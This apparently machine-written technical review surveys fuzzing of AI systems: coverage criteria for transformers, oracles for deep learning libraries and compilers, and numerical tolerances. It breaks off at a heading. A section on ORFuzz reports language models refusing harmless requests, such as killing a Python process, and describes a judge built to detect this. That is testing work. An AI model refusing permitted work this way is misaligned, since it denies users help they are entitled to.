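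Ren and colleagues count four kinds of output: the joined outputs of the attention heads, the projection of these that leaves the attention module, the intermediate activations of the feed-forward module, and its final output. They exclude the queries, keys and values, which are vectors the attention module uses to work out how much each token should draw on the others, because they regard them as parts of the calculation rather than units. However, they suggest in their conclusion that including them might help future criteria detect errors.

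Each unit also has one activation per token, while coverage needs one per input. Ren and colleagues average over the tokens, much as coverage tools for image networks pool over positions. The average is stable and works for texts of any length, but it can hide local effects. If a unit has an activation of 2.0 on one token of a 20-token text and 0 on the other 19, its average is 0.1, which is below every threshold they tried. A misspelled word could easily have such an effect. Taking the maximum over tokens would preserve the effect, but coverage would presumably saturate sooner.

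Criteria that start from a unit's normal range also require the tester to choose the data that define "normal". For a small image classifier, the tester can run the training set through the model. A large language model's training data are enormous and often unpublished, so the tester has to use a sample, and a smaller sample gives narrower ranges that are easier to exceed. Ren and colleagues name the choice and size of this sample as an unsolved problem. A coverage figure for a transformer therefore means little unless the report states the units, the treatment of tokens and the reference data.

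### Errors compared with harmless noise

The study covers six open models, from ALBERT (12 million parameters) to LLaMA (7 billion), and gives detailed results for three: BERT (110 million), which only encodes text; Llama-2 (7 billion), which only generates it; and T5 (220 million), which has both an encoder and a decoder. Four of the six tasks are classification: sorting news by topic, judging sentiment, recognising whether two questions mean the same, and deciding whether one sentence follows from another. The other two are translation and summarisation. Ren and colleagues tested the six criteria above and NLC+, a version of NLC that ignores any input that would lower the score. Counting the three thresholds for neuron coverage and the three values of k separately, this makes 11 settings per model, or 33 configurations across the three models.

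For the classification tasks, Ren and colleagues started with 5,000 texts that the model classified correctly, split equally among the classes. They altered one copy of this set by changing characters or words without changing the model's answer, and another with attack tools that changed the text slightly until the answer flipped. For example, changing "How" to "Htow" was harmless, while changing "medicine" to "medicwne" caused an error. They then added each altered set to the original texts and measured how much coverage rose. Several earlier studies had added only adversarial texts, so nobody could tell whether coverage rose because of the errors or because any new text would have raised it.

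At threshold 0.25, BERT's neuron coverage is 1.000 on the original texts, so no adversarial text can raise it. Llama-2's is 0.966 at that threshold and 0.371 at threshold 0.75. One attack raises the latter to 0.417. The same attack raises Llama-2's boundary coverage from 0.450 to 0.675, but harmless noise raises it nearly as much, so the increase is not good evidence that boundary coverage responds to errors in particular. The table gives the average rise for each type of model, first from noise and then from errors.

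| Criterion | Decoder only: noise / errors | Encoder only: noise / errors | Encoder and decoder: noise / errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron coverage, t = 0.25 | 0.002 / 0.002 | 0.000 / 0.000 | 0.000 / 0.001 |
| Neuron coverage, t = 0.75 | 0.019 / 0.041 | 0.024 / 0.026 | 0.028 / 0.030 |
| K-multisection, k = 100 | 0.038 / 0.042 | 0.028 / 0.029 | 0.042 / 0.044 |
| Boundary | 0.216 / 0.221 | 0.193 / 0.198 | 0.208 / 0.199 |
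| NLC | −0.019 / −0.013 | −0.007 / −0.013 | −0.033 / −0.028 |
| Causality-aware | 0.001 / 0.006 | 0.007 / 0.010 | 0.005 / 0.006 |

Overall, errors add only 0.32% more coverage than noise (one passage in the results gives 0.28%). The difference is statistically significant in 16 of the 33 comparisons, including all three for causality-aware coverage, but it is too small to be of much use to a fuzzer, which has to judge inputs one at a time. A gain in coverage shows that a text is new, but gives almost no indication of whether it is closer to an error.

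Neuron coverage at threshold 0.75 is an exception on the decoder-only models, where errors raise it twice as much as noise does. On the encoder-only models, it hardly distinguishes errors from noise. A team that tuned its fuzzer on Llama-2 would have picked a signal that is nearly useless on BERT.

### Whether guidance finds more failures

A weak signal can still help if a fuzzer applies it thousands of times. Ren and colleagues started campaigns from 1,000 texts, generated 10,000 new ones with synonyms, changes of tense and repeated words, and counted the adversarial texts, those that changed the model's answer. Random mutation produced 1,589. Guiding the fuzzer by neuron coverage produced 1,604, by boundary coverage 1,815 and by strong neuron activation coverage 1,801. A fuzzer that kept a text whenever any of the three coverage measures rose produced 2,045.

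The abstract gives this increase as 4.56% and the introduction as 3.35%. The counts match the first figure, but in percentage points, because the share of adversarial texts rises from 15.89% to 20.45%. The combined guidance finds 29% more adversarial texts, a better result than either figure suggests. Neuron coverage alone accounts for almost none of the increase. It adds 15 adversarial texts, while two identical campaigns would typically differ by about 50 if all the texts were independent.

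However, the comparison has a weakness. The guided fuzzer returns promising texts to its pool and mutates them again, so its later texts accumulate several changes, whereas the random baseline appears to mutate only the original texts. Some of the gain may therefore come from accumulating changes, which would happen under any rule for keeping texts. Texts with several changes are also more likely to have actually changed in meaning. A baseline that kept the same number of texts at random would separate the effect of guidance from the effect of accumulated changes.

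For translation and summarisation, Ren and colleagues measured the drop in BLEU, a score for how closely an output matches a reference text. Random mutation lowered BLEU by 7.11%, each criterion alone by less than 8%, and all three criteria together by 10.65%. The pattern is the same as for classification, and the same question about the baseline applies.

### Coverage as a measure of variety

Coverage is better at distinguishing a varied set of tests from a repetitive one. Ren and colleagues compared 5,000 original texts with two repetitive sets, both made by repeatedly altering a small sample of the originals. One repetitive set also had 5,000 texts, and the other was larger. A useful criterion should rank the originals first, the larger repetitive set second and the smaller one last. Coverage ranked them this way in 26 of 33 configurations on classification tasks and in 18 of 22 on translation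 and summarisation.

Boundary, strong activation and causality-aware coverage gave the correct order every time. NLC and NLC+ together did so in three of six classification cases. Neuron coverage failed mainly where it had saturated. At a threshold of 0.25, BERT's neuron coverage was 1.000 on all three sets.

A second experiment tested whether coverage reflects the balance of classes. It compared 2,500 texts from one class, 5,000 from the same class, and 5,000 split evenly between two classes. Coverage rose in that order in 30 of 33 configurations. Most criteria rise whenever a set grows, so the two sets of 5,000 give a fairer comparison. Boundary coverage on Llama-2 was 0.327 for the one-class set and 0.450 for the two-class set.

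These results support using coverage to choose a campaign's seeds or to decide which unlabelled texts are worth labelling. They offer much less support for using it to recognise failures.

### The dispute over NLC

Yuan and colleagues evaluated NLC on nine networks. They reported that it closely tracked the variety of a test set, and that a fuzzer guided by it found more errors and more varied ones. In January 2026, Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (a different team from the one behind Pathfinder) argued in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* that NLC does not qualify as a coverage criterion.

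Their main complaint is that adding tests can lower the NLC score. Suppose two tests give a unit activations of +10 and −10, so the variance is 100. Two more tests with +5 and −5 lower the variance to 62.5, even though the first two tests still cover everything they did before. NLC+ avoids this drop by ignoring the second pair. But if the tests arrive in the opposite order, all four count and the score is 62.5 instead of 100. Kim and colleagues shuffled the test images of two standard datasets 20 times and found that order alone changed the NLC+ score by up to 4.22% on CIFAR-10, the simpler dataset, and up to 10.42% on the other.

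They raise three further objections:

- NLC has no upper limit, so a tester cannot tell from it when to stop.
- The last layer supplied more than 89% of the total on every network they tried, which leaves little of the claim that NLC reflects all the layers.
- Adding up absolute covariances discards their pattern. A layer in which unit 1 varies with unit 2 and unit 2 with unit 3 can get the same score as one in which only units 1 and 3 vary together. Kim and colleagues propose using the determinant of the covariance matrix instead, which separates the two cases (56 against 48 in their example) but costs more to compute and leaves the other problems unsolved.

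Yuan and colleagues do not seem to have published a reply, but Kim and colleagues report a partial answer from the original paper, which argued that network coverage is not comparable to program coverage and that developers should simply try to raise NLC as far as they can. Ren and colleagues' results from October 2026 mostly favour the critics. On Llama-2, NLC fell from 0.180 to between 0.162 and 0.177 when they added adversarial texts, and neither version reliably separated errors from noise on any type of model.

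Some of these faults matter less for a fuzzer than for a tester who wants a coverage percentage. Kim and colleagues accept that NLC can still guide input generation, which only requires comparing one input with another. The dominance of a single layer is more worrying for anyone who changes models, because which layer dominates depends on the size of its activations. On a new architecture, NLC may in effect measure a different part of the network.

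The critique also affects the evidence that coverage tracks variety, because Ren and colleagues took their ranking of varied and repetitive sets from Yuan and colleagues, and Kim and colleagues dispute that ranking. They built a repetitive set from noisy copies of 100 random CIFAR-10 images and compared the overall distribution of the network's activations with that of the full test set. The difference was about 200 times smaller than for a set built from 100 images that resembled one another. A set that looks repetitive to a person can therefore produce varied activations, at least by this measure. The measure is coarse because it pools the activations of many images, and 5,000 different texts are surely more varied to a reader than thousands of near-copies. Still, the 26 out of 33 measures agreement with an assumed ranking that nobody has checked independently for these texts.

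### Earlier doubts and small image models

Researchers have doubted coverage criteria almost since they were introduced. *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) reached the conclusion in its title. According to Kim and colleagues' summary, Harel-Canada and colleagues found in 2020 that raising neuron coverage can make the inputs less natural and can even coincide with finding fewer faults. *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity* (2021) calculated rank correlations between several criteria and the number of faults that test sets revealed. No criterion was significantly correlated across all the models, datasets and set sizes. In *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025), Guo, Tao and colleagues reviewed 89 papers and still listed as open problems how coverage relates to the goals of testing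 and whether the methods carry over between tasks and models.

A tester who decides to use coverage anyway has to pick a criterion. In *FuzzInsight*, Vekariya, Faghih and Pretschner (2026) tested seven criteria with three ways of choosing seeds on four image datasets, running each of the 84 combinations for 15,000 iterations. The datasets contain handwritten digits, house numbers, traffic signs and everyday objects, and the networks are small by current standards. Three of the criteria are neuron, k-multisection and boundary coverage, and the other four use only the network's last layer. The simplest of those four, latent space class dispersion, measures how far the layer's output for an image is from the average output for images of that class.

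No criterion was consistently best. Fuzzing guided by one criterion usually raised the others to within about 5% of the best result. On the everyday objects, a fuzzer guided by k-multisection coverage reached 75.83% of the sections, while one guided by class dispersion reached 79.83% without measuring them. When Vekariya and colleagues retrained the networks on the failures, accuracy on held-out failures improved by similar amounts whichever criterion had guided the search. They recommend class dispersion and two related measures because these run much faster.

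All 84 configurations used some criterion, so the study cannot show how a fuzzer would have done without one. The similar results may mean that every criterion is a good guide, or that none of them matters much. The last-layer criteria also count a mutated image as progress if it lies further out than its parent, and the fuzzer does not strictly limit how much the pixels change, so it may simply be favouring heavier distortion.

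The study also shows that a test set with higher coverage can contain fewer failures. Three of its criteria, called surprise coverage, measure how unusual an input's last-layer output is compared with the training data. One uses estimated likelihood, one uses the distance to the nearest training examples, and one uses the Mahalanobis distance, which accounts for the spread of each class. On house numbers and traffic signs, every set of failing images scored lower than the ordinary test images on the likelihood and nearest-example versions, so ranking test sets by either version would have favoured the ordinary images. The Mahalanobis version ranked every failing set above the ordinary images on traffic signs but gave mixed results on house numbers.

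The choice of seeds had a much larger effect on the share of starting images that led to at least one failure. With TensorFuzz's rule, which favours recently added seeds, that share averaged 6.99%. DeepHunter's rule, which favours seeds the fuzzer has mutated less often, reached 64.61%. Vekariya and colleagues capped the number of mutations per starting image at 100 and reached 77.58%. The size of this gain depends on the data. On images of house numbers, the cap barely beat DeepHunter's rule, by 48.82% to 48.10%.

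### Code coverage or error messages for a library

The exception messages that help a tester repair a harness can also guide the fuzzer. *May the Feedback Be with You!* (Yang, Fang and colleagues, 2025) presents FUEL, a fuzzer that uses both these messages and code coverage. One language model writes a small neural network as a test program, and FUEL runs the program on PyTorch or TensorFlow, both directly and through the library's compiler. FUEL records which lines of the library the program executed if it works, or the exception log if it fails. A second language model condenses this record into a short explanation with a suggestion for the next test.

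Yang and colleagues removed each kind of feedback from FUEL in turn, in campaigns of 1,000 iterations on PyTorch. Without exception logs, FUEL covered about as much code but found four fewer bugs and produced fewer valid programs. Without coverage feedback, it found one fewer bug, and the complete version covered 6.48% more code than this version. These results suggest that exception logs contribute more to finding bugs than a count of newly covered lines does, but the numbers of bugs are small, and a repeat could easily change a difference of one.

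FUEL, for example, found that FractionalMaxPool2d, a pooling operation for two-dimensional data, gave inconsistent results after compilation. The analysing model suggested trying the three-dimensional version, an idea that a rise in coverage could not have conveyed, and that version had a similar bug.

In a 24-hour comparison, TitanFuzz covered more lines than FUEL on both PyTorch (98,487 against 97,195) and TensorFlow, but it found no new bugs, while FUEL found eight in PyTorch and two in TensorFlow. The comparison is a little unfair to TitanFuzz, which mostly tests single operations and has been available since 2023, so developers may have already fixed many of the bugs it can find. Even so, a tester choosing by coverage would have picked TitanFuzz.

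Exception logs should also work well as a feedback signal for another library, provided its error messages identify the rule that the input broke. They will not work for a classifier, which raises no exception when it returns a wrong label. For an application that contains both a model and ordinary software, the logs can help find faults in the software, but the tester still needs another signal for the model.

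### Checking a signal on a new model

Ren and colleagues conclude that the criteria work equally well from 110 million to 7 billion parameters, because the success rates for BERT, T5 and Llama-2 are similar. The three models also differ in architecture, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of size. The leading models of late 2026 are far larger than any of them, and they handle long documents and many-step tasks, while the classification texts in the study were cut off at 128 or 256 tokens. For the closed models, only the developers can read the activations at all. Nobody should assume that a criterion keeps its usefulness over such a distance, and a few cheap tests can show whether it does:

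1. Measure coverage on several hundred ordinary inputs. If it is already close to its maximum, raise the threshold or use more sections. If it stays there, drop the criterion.
2. Shuffle the same inputs and measure again. A score that moves with the order will make campaigns hard to compare.
3. Collect some known failures and an equal number of harmless inputs with changes of the same size and kind. Add each group separately to the ordinary inputs. If both raise coverage by the same amount, the signal detects novelty and not errors.
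4. Run three short campaigns with the same seeds, mutations and budget: one that keeps inputs when the signal rises, one that keeps the same number at random, and one that always returns to the original seeds. Repeat each several times and count distinct failures.

The last test is the most informative because it measures the result the tester wants. If the guided campaign beats only the campaign that returns to the original seeds, the benefit comes from accumulating mutations, which the fuzzer can do without measuring activations. In the third test, somebody has to confirm that the changes to the harmless inputs did not alter the correct answer.

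## Deciding what counts as a failure

Comparing fuzzing campaigns involves counting the failures each one finds, so the result depends on the oracle, the test that decides whether a run failed. Fuzzers for AI systems use four kinds of oracle, which detect crashes, disagreements between two implementations, broken rules, and answers that change after a harmless change to the input. Each kind raises some false alarms and misses some failures, and both rates can change when the fuzzer is applied to a new target.

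### Crashes

A crash oracle flags any run that ends abnormally, for example because the program tried to use memory that does not belong to it. It needs no correct answer for comparison, so it works on libraries, compilers and the ordinary software around a model. But it misses wrong results from runs that end normally, and these are common even in compilers. *Pattern-Guided Graph Synthesis for Suppressing Known Defects in DL Compiler Fuzzing* (Feng, Ma and colleagues, 2026) reports 25 new bugs in three deep learning compilers (TVM, PyTorch Inductor and ONNX Runtime). Fifteen were crashes, and the other ten produced wrong output without any error.

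Many crash reports can also come from the same defect. Feng and colleagues used NeuRI, an existing fuzzer, to generate 10,000 programs for each compiler, then sorted the crash reports by cause. TVM produced 127 reports from four defects, PyTorch Inductor 49 from three, and ONNX Runtime 276 from two. The most common defect in each accounted for 65%, 82% and 99% of the reports, respectively.

Their own fuzzer, Reprise, avoids known bugs while it builds a test program. After they confirm a bug, a person writes down the pattern that triggers it: the operations, the shapes and types of their tensors, and how data flows between them. Reprise adds operations one at a time. If the next one would complete a known pattern, it tries a different operation and keeps the rest of the program.

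One pattern comes from a wrong-output bug in PyTorch Inductor. Softmax turns a list of numbers into probabilities that should add up to 1, so the compiler replaces their sum with exactly 1. In floating-point arithmetic, the sum can be slightly below 1. If the program then rounds that sum down, the uncompiled version returns 0 and the compiled version returns 1. The pattern is a softmax over a dimension with at least two elements, followed by a sum over the same dimension and a rounding down. Writing a pattern took a median of 30 minutes.

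Patterns cut the crash reports from 254 to 25 on TVM and from 594 to 37 on PyTorch Inductor, in one run per configuration. The most common defect accounted for most of the reduction. On TVM, two patterns removed all 216 of its reports, while four patterns for another defect left 25 of its 36 reports. On PyTorch Inductor, 35 of the remaining 37 reports came from a defect that had no pattern. With patterns, Reprise ran 1% to 18% fewer tests and reached about the same coverage, but the experiment does not show that it found more distinct bugs.

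Suppression can also hide bugs. A third TVM defect caused two crashes in the run without patterns and none in the three runs with them. Its structure overlaps with a suppressed defect's, but one of the three runs used no overlapping pattern, so the absence must be at least partly due to chance. Occasional campaigns with the patterns switched off would help catch bugs that the patterns hide. A new compiler also needs new patterns, and a different fuzzer may not be able to use them. Feng and colleagues could not add their method to NeuRI, which builds programs backwards.

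### Disagreement between implementations

A differential test works wherever a second implementation exists, but it cannot detect a mistake that both implementations share. It also needs a tolerance, because two correct implementations rarely agree to the last digit.

Qin and colleagues set FlashFuzz's absolute tolerance at 0.001 and its relative tolerance at 0.01. Tests usually add the two, so that a result a fails against a reference b if

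|a − b| > 0.001 + 0.01 × |b|

Suppose an operation adds 1,000, 0.3 and −1,000, for which the exact answer is 0.3. The device under test adds them in that order, while the reference adds the two large numbers first. Both orders are legitimate. In 32-bit arithmetic, neighbouring numbers near 1,000 are about 0.00006 apart, so the device stores the intermediate sum of 1,000.3 almost exactly. In 16-bit arithmetic they are 0.5 apart, so the device rounds 1,000.3 to 1,000.5, and subtracting 1,000 leaves 0.5.

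| Calculation | Result | Reference | Difference | Allowed | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The sum in 32 bits | 0.299988 | 0.300000 | 0.000012 | 0.0040 | Correct pass |
| The sum in 16 bits | 0.500000 | 0.300049 | 0.199951 | 0.0040 | False alarm |
| 2 ÷ 3 in 32 bits, with a faulty kernel that rounds to 16 | 0.666504 | 0.666667 | 0.000163 | 0.0077 | Missed bug |

The error in the bottom row is well within the tolerance, even though it is more than 5,000 times the largest error that rounding a single 32-bit result of this size can cause. Raising the absolute tolerance to 0.2 would remove the false alarm, but the test would then also accept 0.1 in place of 0.3. The right tolerance also depends on how the kernel stores the running total, not just on the data type. Many GPU kernels read 16-bit numbers but keep the running total in 32 bits, and with such a kernel both orders of this sum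 give the same answer.

Real kernels show the same problems. Shi (2026), in *Beyond atol and rtol*, replayed a bug in which the LayerNorm operation in Liger-Kernel, an open-source kernel library, saved intermediate statistics in too few bits. The project's own test missed it in all 20 runs. In another case the reference was inaccurate. A correct Liger kernel returned 0.001465, in agreement with a 64-bit calculation, while PyTorch's 16-bit reference returned 0.001816. The tolerance needed also varied with the inputs. Correct versions of one kernel needed 0.00625 on ordinary inputs and 0.125 on rows of values close to zero.

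A tester can instead derive the tolerance from measured errors. Sarkar (2026), in *Operator-Aware Mixed-Precision Tolerance Calibration for Tensor Kernels*, ran correct kernels and set the tolerance for each operation and data type at 1.5 times the 95th percentile of their largest errors. The new tolerances were up to 2,184 times tighter than the old ones. They raised the share of faulty runs caught from 73.2% to 82.4%, but also raised false alarms from 0 to 20 in 1,882 correct runs.

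That false-alarm rate of 1.1% is probably too low for new inputs, because Sarkar measured it on the same runs used to set the tolerances. When Shi applied the same method to three kernel libraries and tested it on later runs, it flagged 31% to 41% of correct results, and at least 90% of those on rows close to zero.

Shi's tool, numoracle, calculates a separate tolerance for every element of every output. The tester writes a short reference program that records where the kernel rounds and to which format, and numoracle uses it to calculate how far a correct kernel's output could deviate on that input. It raised no false alarm in 33,960 runs on each of two GPUs. On one of them it caught 116 of 124 planted faults that changed the output, compared with 59 to 83 for four fixed tolerances. The check typically takes about 80 times as long as the kernel, and each new GPU needs fresh calibration.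 *TAO* (2025), which compares results across devices, bounds the error of one operation at a time because carrying the bounds through an entire deep model is impractical.

### Comparing seven frameworks

A CPU kernel and a GPU kernel from the same library may share a mistake, but a rival library is less likely to. Duan, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Testing Deep Learning Library APIs via Cross-Framework Differential Fuzzing*, present XAMT, which compares PyTorch, TensorFlow, Keras, JAX, MindSpore, PaddlePaddle and Chainer. It has to establish which functions are equivalent before it can compare them:

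1. Translate the names. A hand-made list maps PyTorch's clamp and TensorFlow's clip_by_value to the common name "clip".
2. Translate the arguments. XAMT treats "dim", "axis" and "axes" as one role, for example. The list covers 111 names and 24 roles.
3. Run every pair of candidates on the same ordinary input. Of 20,202 pairs, 11,591 agreed, 1,448 failed to run or disagreed, and XAMT had no common way to call the other 7,163.
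4. Join the agreeing pairs into groups and check that all members of a group agree. This left 676 groups with 2,563 functions.

The trial runs remove many false alarms. Without them, XAMT produced 194 candidate bugs instead of 109. In 184 of the rejected pairs, both functions ran but gave different results, and none of these differences was good evidence of a bug. Some pairs were not true equivalents, some had different defaults, and some differed by acceptable rounding.

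Of those 109 candidates, 72 could be reproduced and were confirmed against documentation or an independent calculation. Four were crashes and 68 were inconsistent outputs. Developers had confirmed 25 of the 72 and fixed 23, while 41 reports were still pending and six had other outcomes. The pending reports included all 27 sent to MindSpore, so the share of false alarms is still uncertain. The confirmed bugs include a TensorFlow function that returned infinity where the answer was about 3.83, and a Keras function that treated infinity as unequal to itself.

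Duan and colleagues replayed 50 of the inconsistencies on both CPU and GPU, and the two devices agreed every time, so a CPU–GPU test would have missed all 50 on those inputs. CPU–GPU tests also find bugs that the other comparison misses, since 14 of the 42 confirmed or pending bugs that Qin and colleagues found were inconsistencies between CPU and GPU.

Most of XAMT's findings do not depend on the exact tolerance. XAMT used an absolute tolerance of 0.001, and 60 of the 68 inconsistencies remained at 0.01. All 68 also remained at 0.0001, but this replay covered only cases already flagged at 0.001, so it does not measure how many new false alarms the tighter tolerance would cause.

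A disagreement between libraries is not enough to tell which one is faulty. *Deep Learning Framework Testing via Heuristic Guidance Based on Multiple Model Measurements* (2025) describes a vote among frameworks, but the majority can be wrong, especially if its members share code. Keras ran on top of TensorFlow in Duan and colleagues' tests, so their votes would not be fully independent.

### Stated rules and the ORFuzz judge

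An oracle can also check a written rule, for example that a simulated car must not hit anything. This works for any target whose required behaviour people can specify, even if it has no second implementation, but it misses any failure the rule doesn't cover. Many rules for language models also contain words such as "harmless", which a program cannot check directly.

*ORFUZZ* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a fuzzer that looks for harmless requests that a language model refuses, such as a question about how to "kill" a Python process. A response counts as a failure if the request is harmless, the model refuses it, and the reason for the refusal is safety.

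To define "harmless", 20 volunteers reviewed 2,500 pairs of requests and answers. The requests came from four datasets and the answers from five small open models. A request counted as toxic if more than half the volunteers thought so, with "not sure" counting as half a vote. The volunteers agreed only moderately, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.552 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). They split evenly on a request for help with a replica university degree as a prop. They also judged about half the sampled requests from one supposedly harmless dataset to be toxic.

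Zhang and colleagues then trained two copies of a 14-billion-parameter language model on these votes. One estimates the probability that a request is toxic, and the other estimates the probability that the model under test answered it. For the third condition, ORFuzz prompts the model under test to explain why it refused. Suppose the toxicity estimate is 0.2, the estimate that the model answered is 0.1, and the model's reply implies a 0.75 probability that safety was the reason. The probability of a safety refusal is then 0.75 × (1 − 0.1) = 0.675. With both thresholds at 0.5, ORFuzz records a failure.

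The judge matched the volunteers' majority far better than general-purpose models did. Its F1 score, which accounts for both false alarms and misses and is at best 1, was 0.86 for toxicity and 0.97 for answering, compared with 0.63 and 0.43 for GPT-4o. However, the way the data was split made the test easier. Each request appeared with five different answers, and Zhang and colleagues describe splitting the pairs at random into training and test sets. Nearly every test request would then also have appeared in training with another model's answer, so the toxicity score is weak evidence of how well the judge handles unfamiliar requests.

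The test also held back no model and no topic, although ORFuzz later used the judge on five further models. Evidence from another kind of judge suggests that this is risky. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, measured how well language models judge whether an answer is correct, using

J = sensitivity + specificity − 1

Here sensitivity is the share of correct answers that the judge accepts, and specificity is the share of wrong answers that it rejects. A perfect judge has a J of 1, and one that guesses has a J of 0. On maths questions, one judge had a J of 0.64 for answers from Gemma 3 and 0.67 for answers from Qwen 2.5. On biology questions, its J was 0.18 and 0.53 respectively. In one comparison, applying one model's calibration to both models led to a confident conclusion that the worse model was better. Recognising a refusal is probably easier than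 marking biology answers, so the drop in J may be smaller for ORFuzz, but nobody has measured it.

Even a small drop would matter, because the failures are rare. ORFuzz's judge flagged an average of 6.98% of the generated requests, ranging from 16% on Llama-3.1 to 1.33% on Phi-3.5. A standard correction, which Fiedler also examines, estimates the true rate from the flagged rate:

true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / J

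A failure oracle's sensitivity is the share of real failures it flags, and its specificity is the share of harmless runs it passes. If an oracle with a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.97 flags 7% of requests, the true failure rate is 5.2%. If specificity falls to 0.94 on a new model, the same 7% implies a true rate of only 1.4%. The search can make this error worse. ORFuzz, for example, uses its judge's scores to choose its next seeds and mutations, so it may drift towards toxic requests that the judge misclassifies as harmless.

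### Inconsistency under a harmless change

U-Fuzz checks that a paraphrased question gets the same answer, which is a form of metamorphic testing. This method suits classifiers, language models and agents, but it misses answers that are wrong both before and after the input is changed.

*Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* (2025) reports about 561,000 such tests on three older language models, using 36 kinds of change. Some of these changes should alter the answer in a predictable way, such as reversing it. The models broke the expected relation in 18% of tests. The original answer was wrong according to the dataset but not flagged by the oracle in about 27% of tests, and wrong and flagged in 10%. The oracle missed almost three quarters of the wrong answers, although some of these were acceptable answers that the dataset did not list.

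People checked 967 of the alarms by hand and judged 62% of them to be real failures. False alarms most often came from changes to the input that were wrongly assumed to be harmless. For example, one misspelling turned "capital" into "apitpul", which a reader might not recognise. Changing "great" to "superb" doesn't alter a question's meaning, but it can rightly raise a film review's sentiment score. The rate of false alarms therefore depends on the task. *LLMORPH* (2026), which describes the tool behind these tests, reports rates from 0% to 70% across tasks and kinds of change.

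Free-form answers also need a measure of similarity, and *From Untestable to Testable* (2026) points out that this measure becomes part of the oracle. The 2025 study counted two answers as the same if their similarity score was above 0.8, a threshold its authors chose by labelling examples. Like a numerical tolerance, this threshold can fail on a new task. The score often failed to match "unknown" with other ways of saying that the text gave no answer.

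Repeating a test filters out only some false alarms. False alarms caused by a bad change to the input recurred in all ten runs in 46% of cases, compared with 21% for real failures. Keeping only alarms that always recur would discard most real failures and keep nearly half of those false alarms.

### Calibrating an oracle on a new target

The same procedure works for a tolerance, a judge or a similarity threshold:

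1. Run a short campaign on the new target and sample both the flagged runs and the runs that passed. Include every operation, data type or topic that matters. If real failures are scarce, add planted faults or old bugs, together with their fixed versions.
2. Have two people label the sample without seeing the oracle's verdicts. If they often disagree, make the rule more precise before changing any threshold. For numerical results, replace the labels with a 64-bit calculation where possible.
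3. Estimate the false alarms and the misses. Suppose the oracle flags 100 of 1,000 runs, and 60 of these are real failures. The labellers also check 200 of the 900 passed runs and find four failures, which implies about 18 among all 900. The oracle then has 40 false alarms and misses 18 of about 78 failures, or 23%. Four is a small number, however, and the true count of missed failures could plausibly be anywhere from 5 to 45.
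4. Adjust the part that causes most of the errors. That may mean a separate tolerance for one data type, a different threshold for the judge, or dropping a change that often alters the meaning.
5. Label a fresh sample with different inputs and measure again. The sample used for the adjustment will make the oracle look better than it is, as Sarkar's tolerances did.

Testers need to label at least a small new sample when the GPU, model version or topic changes. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) notes that most evaluations give only the judge's raw rate. A campaign report should also give the corrected rate and a confidence interval that reflects the size of the labelled sample. If J is close to zero on the new target, the correction becomes unstable, and the tester needs a better oracle or must label the failures by hand.

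## Moving a fuzzer to another compiler, framework or device

Frameworks, compilers and device code each take a different kind of input, and how easily a fuzzer moves to a new product depends largely on which kind it generates.

### One small model from Python to the chip

In their survey of library testing, Zhang and colleagues use a small model with a convolution, a reshape (which rearranges a tensor's values without changing them) and a linear layer (which multiplies by a matrix of weights). Such a model goes through four stages:

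1. Capture. The developer writes the model in Python, and the compiler's front end turns it into a graph of operations. PyTorch's front end, TorchDynamo, does this by simulating the program's bytecode, the low-level instructions that Python runs. A fuzzer for this stage has to generate Python code with classes, loops and exceptions. It can find programs whose graph computes something different from the original.
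2. Graph passes. The compiler simplifies the graph. In this example it deletes the reshape as redundant. A fuzzer has to generate valid graphs of several operations, and it can find faulty simplifications and mergers.
3. Low-level passes. The compiler rewrites the graph as loops over memory, then splits, unrolls and distributes them among threads. A fuzzer has to generate programs in the compiler's own low-level language, and it can find memory errors and faulty loop arithmetic.
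4. Device code. The convolution ends up as a matrix multiplication called cublasSgemm, from NVIDIA's library cuBLAS. For 16-bit numbers, cuBLAS has a separate function, cublasHgemm, so changing one data type in the graph exercises different device code. A fuzzer has to vary shapes and types on the actual device, and it can find faulty kernels.

A fuzzer that starts at an early stage also exercises the later ones, but only with whatever the early stages pass on.

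### How NNSmith builds valid graphs

*NNSmith* (Liu, Tan and colleagues, 2022) presents a fuzzer that starts with the graph. A person writes a short specification for each operation, listing the permitted data types and numbers of dimensions, the conditions on the inputs and settings, and a formula for the output shape. NNSmith adds operations one at a time and uses Z3, a general-purpose constraint solver, to check whether all the conditions can still be met together.

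Suppose the graph starts with a placeholder for a batch of images of unknown shape (n, c, h, w). NNSmith adds a convolution with two 3-by-3 filters, which move one pixel at a time and use no padding. The specification requires h and w to be at least 3, and it gives the output shape as (n, 2, h − 2, w − 2). Next, NNSmith tries to add a reshape to (62, 62, 2). This needs exactly 7,688 values, so the new condition is

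n × 2 × (h − 2) × (w − 2) = 7,688

One solution is n = 1 and h = w = 64, so NNSmith keeps the reshape. If the reshape needed 7,689 values, there would be no solution, because the left side is always even. NNSmith would then leave the reshape out. NNSmith can also extend the graph backwards by replacing a placeholder with an operation whose output fits in its place. Any placeholders left at the end become inputs or weights.

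A solver that can choose any length of at least 1 for a tensor's dimensions tends to choose 1, which would make the graphs too uniform to trigger some bugs. For example, one crash in TVM, an open-source compiler, occurs when a program adds a tensor of shape (1, 1, 48) to a convolution's output of shape (1, 2, 1, 48), but not when the added tensor has shape (1, 1, 1). NNSmith therefore restricts each length to a random range, and drops a random half of these limits whenever they make the problem unsolvable. The ranges doubled the number of distinct operations that NNSmith tried in four hours, but increased total coverage by at most 2.3%.

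GraphFuzzer, an earlier tool, connects mismatched tensors by cutting or padding them to size. In the TVM example, the extra cutting step hides the crash.

A valid graph can still produce results that a differential test cannot use. With PyTorch's default weights, 56.8% of NNSmith's 20-operation graphs produced an infinity or an undefined value at some point. NNSmith finds the first operation that does this and measures how far its input lies outside the permitted range, for example by adding up the sizes of the negative inputs to a square root. It then adjusts the model's inputs and weights to reduce this measure. For graphs of ten operations, the search succeeded 98% of the time and took an average of 3.5 milliseconds, compared with 83 milliseconds to generate the graph.

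### Why the graphs carry over, and where they stop

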